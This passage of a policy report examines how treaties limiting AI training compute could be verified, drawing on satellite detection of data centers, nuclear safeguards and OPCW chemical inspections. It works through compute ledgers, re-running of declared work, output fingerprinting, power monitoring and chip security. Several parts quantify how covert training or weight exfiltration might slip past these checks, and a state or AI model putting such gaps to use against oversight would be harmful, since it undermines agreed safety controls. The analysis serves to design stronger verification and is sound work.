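| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled plant, beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Some factories, hospitals and campuses, mostly with much larger buildings | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, shaped like long boxes | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
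| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

The clue to a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of cooling for a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. Because the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, that 3% still amounts to well over 100,000 buildings. Most of their towers should be compact rooftop models, and analysts would have to distinguish them from the tall arrays on the ground that a data center of this size needs.

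Cooling equipment does not distinguish a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents, because air-cooled chillers are common on ordinary buildings. Central chillers of some kind serve 19% of American commercial floorspace. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Sharper pictures from aircraft would not solve this, because they also show only the outside of a building, and a government can refuse to allow the flights.

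Small lawful data centers far outnumber large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because it omits many Chinese and company-owned sites. Inspectors could plausibly check inside a thousand buildings. Checking 30,000 would take much more work, and inspectors would first have to pick them out from millions of other buildings with similar electricity use.

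Electricity records can help narrow the search. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, while a data center's demand stays nearly flat. Cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also have nearly flat demand, but the mistakes analysts make with power records should differ from those they make with satellite images. Suppose analysts wrongly flag 100 ordinary buildings using images, and would wrongly flag 5% of such buildings using power records. If the errors are unrelated, only about five buildings will be on both lists. However, inspectors who search only the sites on both lists will miss more real data centers. If each method alone finds 90% of them, only 81% will be on both lists. Inspectors also need utilities to hand over the power records, whereas they can get satellite images without anyone's permission.

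Other sensors add less to a search. Instruments can detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment only near the site, so they can confirm a suspected data center but are of little use for finding an unknown one. Intercepting communications also helps little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the data center's internal network.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this number comes from a single public study, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't rule out detecting smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

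They give no firm lower limit on the size at which a deliberately hidden site could be detected. They consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Roughly one million chips might remain without a known owner, which sets only a loose upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that a state could in principle train a frontier model on the seabed, but that this is comparatively unlikely because large runs need constant hands-on maintenance and construction would be conspicuous.

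### Which limits satellites could support

A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is the easiest to support with remote detection. Finishing a run of that size in a month takes about a million H100s, and by late November 2026 Epoch AI knew of only two sites with that much compute, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. Finishing a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in a month takes a site of about 100 megawatts, which is still ten times Clymer's threshold.

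A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> has no such margin, because a month-long run needs a site of about 10,000 H100s, which is at the edge of reliable detection. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose this threshold, but their proposal contains none of the measures for finding hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten looked for, so it would have to rely on controlling the supply of chips. At a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, a run needs only 1,000 H100s. A site that small is well below the size that can be reliably detected, and the building can look like a supermarket from above.

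Scher and colleagues, who propose that lower limit, intend to verify it by tracking chips. Their agreement would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Such a cluster draws around 16 kilowatts, about a sixth as much as the smallest site in the table. Satellite images could not show whether owners had complied, so verification would depend on the quality of the chip register.

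Assuming a one-month run also makes remote detection look more effective than it is. A FLOP limit applies to the total, however long the run takes, and a site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in nine and a half months. To enforce that limit with confidence, verifiers would have to look for sites barely large enough to detect remotely, not only for those ten times larger.

As chips become more efficient, a data center will be able to do more computation before it draws enough power to be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the ratio at today's largest sites. Ten megawatts would support about 14,000 at the ratio of Google's third Omaha building, and about 50,000 at the ratio projected for the fifth. With 50,000, a site that was only just detectable could complete a training run of about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP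 in a month.

This would matter less if governments registered every new chip at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden capacity would then belong at the start of an agreement. They still expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as compute limits are lowered, because tracking and monitoring deal with chips inspectors already know about.

### Data centers compared with nuclear plants

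A frontier data center is much larger and hotter than a uranium enrichment plant that could supply a bomb programme. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year takes about 5,000 units of separation work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort), and modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours for each unit. That averages less than 30 kilowatts, about what 30 H100s need. Such a plant would therefore use less power and give off less heat than the smallest data center in the table. This helps explain why intelligence agencies were so important in finding Natanz and Fordow.

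Plutonium production is easier to detect. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so making 8 kg in a year takes about 25 megawatts, comparable to the heat from a site with 25,000 H100s. Large power reactors produce far more heat. Teague and colleagues cite a study in which satellites tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear power station in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres. The reprocessing plant that extracts the plutonium produces much less heat, but it needs thick shielding and releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind.

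Undeclared data centers are easier to confuse with lawful industry than undeclared nuclear facilities are. Few civilian businesses have any reason to enrich uranium or dissolve spent fuel, so even a particle of enriched uranium in an unexpected place needs an explanation. Thousands of companies have a reason to run a building full of computers. The warm air from such a building is easy to detect, but it is the same whether the computers are doing a forbidden training run or serving a bank.

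Uranium enrichment was much easier to find when it used more electricity. Gaseous diffusion, the method used in the large American plants of the Cold War, needed about fifty times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same work. As enrichment became more efficient, heat and power use became poor guides to where it was taking place, and inspectors had to rely more on purchases, uranium particles and intelligence. AI chips are also becoming more efficient, but inspectors could recognise racks of them in a single visit to a suspected data center if the government and the owner allowed it.

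## Inspecting ordinary industry: the chemical weapons record

Chemical companies have let international inspectors into their plants since 1997. By the end of August 2025, inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Most of these plants make lawful products such as medicines, pesticides and dyes, but similar reactors and pipes could make nerve agents or their ingredients.

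### A ban on purposes, with lists to make it checkable

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount that fit that use. For example, a waterworks can legally hold chlorine to disinfect water, but chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The definition also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written.

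The convention's definition of a chemical weapon also covers chemicals that are not on its lists. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unlisted toxin first found in a frog. The Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity breaks the convention, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

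Inspectors can't check the purpose of every chemical in the world, so the convention has three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare. The yearly amounts below come from the OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the last column comes from the Director-General's 2026 statement.

| Category | What it covers | States must declare | Inspectors may visit | Inspections in 2025 |
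|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and ricin | Research and medical facilities making over 100 g | Every declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some lawful uses that industry doesn't make in large amounts | Plants above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Plants above ten times those amounts | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Plants making over 30 tonnes | Plants making over 200 tonnes | 10 |
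| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Plants making over 200 tonnes, or over 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Plants making over 200 tonnes | 130 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 200 inspections in 2025 were at plants that had declared unlisted chemicals. Inspectors visit these plants because of what the equipment could make, which is also the reason to inspect a data center.

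In recent years the OPCW has counted roughly 5,000 industrial sites as open to inspection. At 200 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 25 years, and it would have a one-in-three chance of at least one visit in a decade. Inspectors visit Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites more often, and the others less often. The organisation planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* welcomed as a return to an earlier level. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that rising travel costs and poor security might prevent inspectors from completing that year's plan.

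### A routine inspection from notice to report

The government receives at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals. Officials meet the inspectors and escort them throughout the visit. India's CWC National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW, instructs its escorts to clear up ambiguities and protect the plant's confidential information. Plant managers brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the site's layout, processes and safety rules, and the inspectors then draw up an inspection plan.

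Inspectors follow the declared chemical through the plant, from the delivery of raw materials to the reactors, storage tanks and waste treatment. They check stocks, production records and equipment capacity against the declaration. If a company declares using 40 tonnes of a listed ingredient, for example, its output, stocks and waste should account for about 40 tonnes.

Inspectors also check that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, and they can analyse samples on site. The instrument has a mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so inspectors don't learn what else is in the company's recipe.

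A visit to a Schedule 2 plant can last up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 plants and those that make unlisted chemicals, inspectors give longer notice, 120 hours, and normally stay no more than 24 hours. Within a day of finishing, they go through their preliminary findings with their hosts. They write a factual report within ten days, and the government may attach comments. The Director-General receives both within 30 days of the inspection.

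### Challenge inspections and managed access

The right to demand a challenge inspection covers any site, declared or not. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers this the most significant part of the convention. The timetable below comes from the treaty's verification annex, as given in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

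| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| Within 36 hours | The state brings the team to the perimeter (24 hours for a declared facility) |
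| Within 108 hours | The state gives access inside the perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection, unless the state agrees to extend it |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return | Preliminary report |

A government could have five days between learning which undeclared site inspectors want to see and letting them in. During that time, the inspectors may watch the exits, check departing vehicles and take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Chemical residues often last much longer than five days, so evidence often survives the delay.

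Inside, the two sides negotiate managed access. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covers is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

One option is to let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random. If one of a base's 20 buildings is used for weapons work, inspectors who may enter five have a 25% chance of entering it. If four are used for weapons work, the chance of entering at least one is 72%. The host may also restrict the analysis of samples to listed chemicals and their breakdown products. This protects industrial recipes, but it makes the inspection least able to detect new agents.

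### How companies came to accept inspectors

Chemical industry associations in the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in the 1980s, and governments tested draft procedures in trial inspections at working plants. Companies could therefore object to specific intrusions before the rules were final. They also had reputations to repair, after reports that Western firms had supplied weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya.

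Companies had been consulted on the inspections, and trade gave them another reason to support the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American manufacturers' association lobbied in favour and warned that staying out could cost companies up to $600 million a year in sales.

The United States accepted the convention's inspections with limits. The US law that put the convention into effect allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. These provisions weaken the American case for demanding unrestricted access elsewhere.

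### Why no state has demanded a challenge inspection

No member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the convention took effect. The voting rules favour the member requesting an inspection, so they don't explain the lack of requests. Wasil and colleagues note that stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council within 12 hours. At least 31 of the council's 41 members would have to vote against it.

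Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use the procedure when the suspected violator has a great power behind it. Their argument fits the case of Syria, which Russia protected at the UN Security Council. Russia alone could not have voted down an inspection, but it could shield Syria from the consequences of a damning report and retaliate against the accuser.

States plausibly have other reasons not to request an inspection, even when the suspect has no such ally. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim it has been cleared and may demand an inspection in return. States also have less confrontational options. Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance instead, and in three visits OPCW experts confirmed the presence of CS, a riot control agent, in samples from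 the front line. Governments rarely publish their reasons for not accusing another state, so it is hard to judge how much each reason matters.

The OPCW's Director-General told members in March 2026 that the organisation had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to make an accusation. That would make each inspection politically easier, but states would first have to agree on what counts as unusual, and false alarms could expose secrets for no benefit.

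### Destroying what states declared

The destruction of declared stocks is the convention's clearest success. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's CWC National Authority, and in July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of these stocks. Members also declared 97 former production facilities, of which they have destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Inspectors still visit some of the converted facilities. By August 2025, the OPCW had made 3,518 inspections related to weapons and their production sites.

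Inspectors can verify destruction well because the government has told them what exists and where. They can count shells and containers, analyse the contents, stay at the plant while it operates and follow each batch until nothing usable is left. The government wants them to see the work because it can use their confirmation to prove that it has complied.

Some declared weapons remain, mainly those that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026. More importantly, the 72,304 tonnes include only what governments chose to report. After Muammar Gaddafi lost power in 2011, Libya's new government reported mustard gas and munitions that he had not declared, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

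### What Syria left out

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. An international mission then removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and in January 2016 the OPCW verified that the declared stock was gone. Yet Syrian forces continued to use chemical weapons. An OPCW investigation published in January 2026 found reasonable grounds to believe that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

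From 2014 the OPCW reported 26 unresolved issues with Syria's declaration, some of which involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. By March 2026 it had resolved only seven. As with North Korea's plutonium, inspectors could show that the declaration was unreliable but couldn't find what was missing.

OPCW inspectors gained better access in Syria after Assad's fall in December 2024. By November 2025 they had visited 19 sites, and the documents and interviews they collected confirmed that Assad's government had deliberately left important parts of the programme out of its declaration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Syria had originally declared 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026), but the OPCW now thinks more than 100 may have been involved.

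The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations. A UN official told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta (United Nations, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Russia's delegate said that the OPCW had compromised itself and that the findings needed careful, depoliticised checks. Syria's new government has an interest in discrediting Assad, but the munitions are stronger evidence than its testimony.

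Destruction followed quickly. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, reports that Syria announced in November that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

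Even a cooperative government may be unable to account fully for its chemical weapons. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were. A day later they said the cylinders had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard in December. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts his country will ever produce a completely accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

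### New agents and small producers

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the Cold War. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but the convention's lists did not include the agents. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

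The purpose-based ban had always covered Novichok agents, but states didn't have to declare them as listed chemicals, and routine inspections weren't designed to look for them. In November 2019, members added several groups of them to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the lists since 1997, and it took effect in June 2020. Two months later, somebody poisoned Navalny, who survived that attack, with a nerve agent from the same family. Laboratories could identify such agents after an attack, but the OPCW found that even the amended lists did not include this one.

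Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, shows how hard it is to detect small-scale production. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, routine inspections would have had little chance of finding the cult because they cover declared sites. The cult made only tens of kilograms of sarin, while the declaration threshold for many Schedule 2 ingredients is a tonne.

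The cult also built a plant to make sarin by the tonne. It never worked as intended, but neighbours complained about the smell, and police found traces of sarin in nearby soil four months before the subway attack. Handling this evidence was a job for local police rather than an international inspectorate.

### Whether the ban needs certainty

A ban can be worthwhile without proof that every laboratory is free of chemical weapons. To affect a war with them, an army would need tonnes of agent, along with munitions, stores and trained soldiers, which would leave far more evidence than a few kilograms in a laboratory. Governments also have to consider the consequences of using the weapons. OPCW investigators have attributed several attacks to Syrian forces, and the convention gives other members agreed grounds for punishing such attacks. By this standard, the convention has achieved a great deal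 by removing arsenals that could have killed on a much larger scale.

Syria is the main evidence against relying on deterrence. Its government used chemical weapons after joining the convention, while under investigation, and again after American air strikes. How many other states the convention has restrained is hard to know, since most members had no chemical weapons and may never have wanted any. The case for deterrence is strongest for large military stocks and weakest for poisonings, where a tiny amount is enough and an attacker may expect to avoid blame. For AI, the case depends on how much harm a single violation could do, since a developer could copy a forbidden model any number of times, which is not possible with a hidden kilogram of nerve agent.

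### From chemical plants to data centers

Data centers resemble chemical plants in that private companies own most of them, they contain trade secrets and nearly all their work is lawful. There are also far fewer large data centers than chemical plants. Inspectors working at the OPCW's 2025 rate could visit each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue twice a year. But they would be hard to recruit because the pay is much lower than in industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it at $80,000 to $130,000 a year for inspectors, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. A greater difficulty is that inspectors can find residues of earlier work at a chemical plant, but a chip carries no such trace of last month's training run. A plant can also log off its computers to protect secrets without affecting the chemical evidence, but inspectors at a data center would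 need to check the computers themselves. Managed access would therefore need a technical way to check the computation without revealing the owner's data or code.

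## Checking what a known data center is computing

Inspectors who enter a declared data center can count the racks, check serial numbers and confirm that the chips are running. But they won't know what the chips are computing, because a forbidden training run and ordinary service to customers can use the same machines and differ only in software and data.

### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four subgoals, each of which is a claim that inspectors try to confirm.

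| Claim | Example of what inspectors would ask |
|---|---|
| Declared work is reported truly | Did this code and this data really produce this model? |
| Declared work has the required properties | Did the model pass the agreed safety tests? |
| Declared work accounts for all use of known chips | Did the chips have time to do anything else? |
| No hidden clusters exist | Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared? |

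If all four claims are true, nobody can have used thousands of chips for months in breach of the rule. A careful cheat would breach the claim that inspectors check least well. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a breach of any of the first three claims and a 40% chance for the fourth, they would have about a 40% chance of catching that cheat. Inspectors check the fourth claim through chip registers and searches for undeclared sites, while the other three concern what happens inside known buildings.

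Baker and colleagues describe more than 20 mechanisms and group them into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, would cover all four claims by itself. Three layers that each caught 60% of violations would together catch about 94%, provided they failed for unrelated reasons.

| Layer | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip ran | Potentially everything, unless the analysis is confidential | Basic features are common; versions that rivals could trust are not |
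| Network taps | What passed between chips or left the building | Fingerprints of the data, with samples opened in a secure facility | Designs and a pilot |
| Power meters and other physical sensors, plus re-running of samples | How hard the chips worked, and whether the declared work is real | Patterns of activity, and samples opened in a secure facility | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowing | Whatever employees know | Whatever an employee reports | Could start soon |
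| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Who works on what | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Whatever the spying state can obtain | In use, with unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress.

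### Balancing a month of computing

Compute accounting applies the idea behind a nuclear material balance to chip time. Inspectors work out how much computing a known set of chips could have done, subtract the work the owner declared, and check whether the remainder is small enough to ignore. The following invented example covers 10,000 H100s over 30 days.

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity: 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
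| Declared training | 3,000,000 |
| Declared inference | 3,300,000 |
| Declared idle time and repairs | 600,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 300,000 |

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour, so the remaining 300,000 chip-hours would be enough for 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of hidden work. If the accounts might also be wrong by 6% of the data center's capacity, or 432,000 chip-hours, the undeclared work could be anywhere from zero to 732,000 chip-hours, or about 1.05 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The inspectors could rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that month, but not quite one of 10<sup>24</sup>.

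The 6% figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that AI companies keep a ledger of all their computing. Each entry would record the chip-hours used and details such as the kind of work, the type of chip and the model. The companies would publish the totals so that outsiders could see whether they had slowed down. In one illustration, research on making models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen think the basic ledger would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They reached this estimate by reasoning, and nobody has yet tested it on a company's records.

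The remainder corresponds to a nuclear plant's "material unaccounted for", but the other entries rest on weaker evidence than in nuclear accounting. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a sample of the declared plutonium themselves, whereas inspectors in the example can count the chips but take every other entry from the owner's logs.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The company saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code, data and settings it used in between, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Like an IAEA seal, it lets inspectors detect tampering, because the company can't alter a record afterwards without changing its hash.

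Later, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. The company sends the records for those intervals to a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both sides have secured. The cluster loads the weights from the start of an interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. As with the OPCW's chemical analysers, inspectors learn only whether the two sets of weights match.

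The odds are calculated as they are for spot checks on a chip register, so the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the data center. With 3,200 random samples, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, but they can sample only the records they have.

Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, because chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Inspectors who tolerate small differences leave some room for false records. This problem is shrinking for inference, which can be repeated exactly with the same hardware, software and grouping of requests. In 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that makes its own model's answers repeatable with little apparent loss of speed.

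The trusted cluster could also run safety tests on a declared model and report the scores without releasing the weights. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a system whose main parts are a mutually verified data center for such private checks and simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware at ordinary data centers.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace some of the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a company can commit to a particular model and later prove that that model produced a given response. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes re-running samples in a facility with no outside connections, with such proofs as a backup until they mature. Neither method is enough alone, because a company could account truthfully for everything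 it declared and still have used spare chips for something else.

### Fingerprinting what leaves the building

At Votkinsk, American inspectors checked what came out of the factory gate. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something similar for data. They would route every cable between a data center and the outside world through a gateway, which handles outgoing traffic as follows:

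1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents and passes only the hash to the inspectors.
3. The owner stores the full contents.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching records to a secure facility.
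5. The facility repeats the computation and checks that the result gives the same hash.

Incoming requests also pass through the gateway, so the records link each answer to the request that produced it. If the declared work accounts for all the traffic and would have kept the chips busy, little capacity is left for undeclared work.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Simple glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the owner receives a copy of everything sent to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The inspectors can monitor the owner's equipment in the same way. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side supplies half of the input used to generate them, so neither can control the result.

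Hashes protect secrets less well when the message is very short. An AI model typically chooses each token, or piece of text, from about 200,000 possibilities. If every token had its own hash, inspectors could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend combining at least ten tokens in each hash, which makes guessing impractical.

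A data center with 100,000 chips generating 200 million tokens a second would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. Better data handling could shrink the total by orders of magnitude.

Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at the higher speeds, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Two other limits are more serious. The gateway checks what leaves the building, so it can't by itself prevent hidden computation inside. The design also assumes that data can't leave the building any other way, which inspectors would have to establish by physical monitoring.

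When inspectors can't re-run inference exactly, some of the information in its output also goes unverified. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that adds up to 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would eliminate nearly all of this unverified information.

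### What a power meter can measure

Inspectors can fit a power meter to an existing data center without relying on the owner's chips or software. But the readings are hard to convert into an amount of computation, because the energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format and the data, and a meter registers only the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how much undeclared work this uncertainty could conceal on Nvidia A100 chips. It gives the amount as a share of what a chip could do running declared work at full speed for the whole period.

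| What inspectors know besides the energy total | Most undeclared work they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also, the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also, that undeclared work needs at least as much energy per operation as two tested examples from language models | 7.1% |
| Also, that the chip stayed loaded and ready throughout | 5.9% |

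The first figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than the declared kind. All four figures are worst cases, and a real cheat might not be able to reach them. In a practical test, however, Kimpson and colleagues ran undeclared work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than honest work could have used, so a power meter alone is a weak check.

The lower figures depend on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. To use the energy figure from a re-run, inspectors must know the chip's clock speed during the original work, and they have no deployable method for finding it. Without the clock speed, about 100% of capacity is still in doubt after a re-run. The 5.9% is close to the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve with auditing, but it applies to one model of chip under favourable assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their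 calculation to a facility with thousands of chips.

Power readings are better for identifying the kind of computation. Training repeats a cycle of calculating and updating weights, so its power use has a recognisable rhythm. In earlier research, programs that learned from examples of training and inference could tell them apart with accuracies of 97% and 98%. They did worse on some disguised training that was not in their examples, and in one case detected only 43% of it.

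In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reversed the approach. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, recorded the current about 200,000 times a second, and fitted a program only to the permitted activities, inference and idling. The program raised an alarm whenever the current matched neither. On a separate day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

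At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and a large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips together, so inspectors could disregard isolated ones. The reference recording of permitted work is a bigger concern. If it leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which alert inspectors to the problem. But the monitor may miss hidden training, without any sign of failure, if the recording includes training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson also used a small model on a single chip, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

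*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses the harder problem of recognising training from the power draw of an entire data center, where one large job runs among many smaller ones. It uses modelled power readings, so the method has not yet been tested at a working site.

### Security features inside the chips

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Many processors already have secure boot, which lets them start only software with an approved digital signature. Some also offer confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip processes it and can issue a signed statement of what software is running. Chips running approved software could log their work, and a trusted facility could compare the logs with the owner's declaration. Baker and colleagues think such features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error of any layer.

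A signed log is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it. Chinese inspectors would have to trust American-designed chips, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique can reliably rule out secret alterations to chips by a highly capable adversary. Nobody can repair such an alteration after manufacture. Rivals could adopt a fully open design that both had examined, but they would still have to confirm that the factory followed it, and might have to replace older chips.

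Some versions would let an outside authority block forbidden work as well as record it. That would combine verification with enforcement and could give whoever held the controls great power over another country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any decision to block work.

### Asking the people who work there

Many employees work on frontier AI development, and some of them would know about a large violation. Alongside hardware and software, the United Nations brief on verification lists whistleblower protection, which would let staff confirm or contradict their employers' claims. Such protection needs no new technology and could cover all four claims.

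Whistleblowing is a stronger check when more people know about a violation. If 200 employees knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten employees, it would be only 10%. In practice, the chances would not be independent, since a government could choose loyal staff and punish anyone who spoke. Baker and colleagues propose confidential channels only for reporting breaches of the agreement, which would give companies less reason to fear for their trade secrets.

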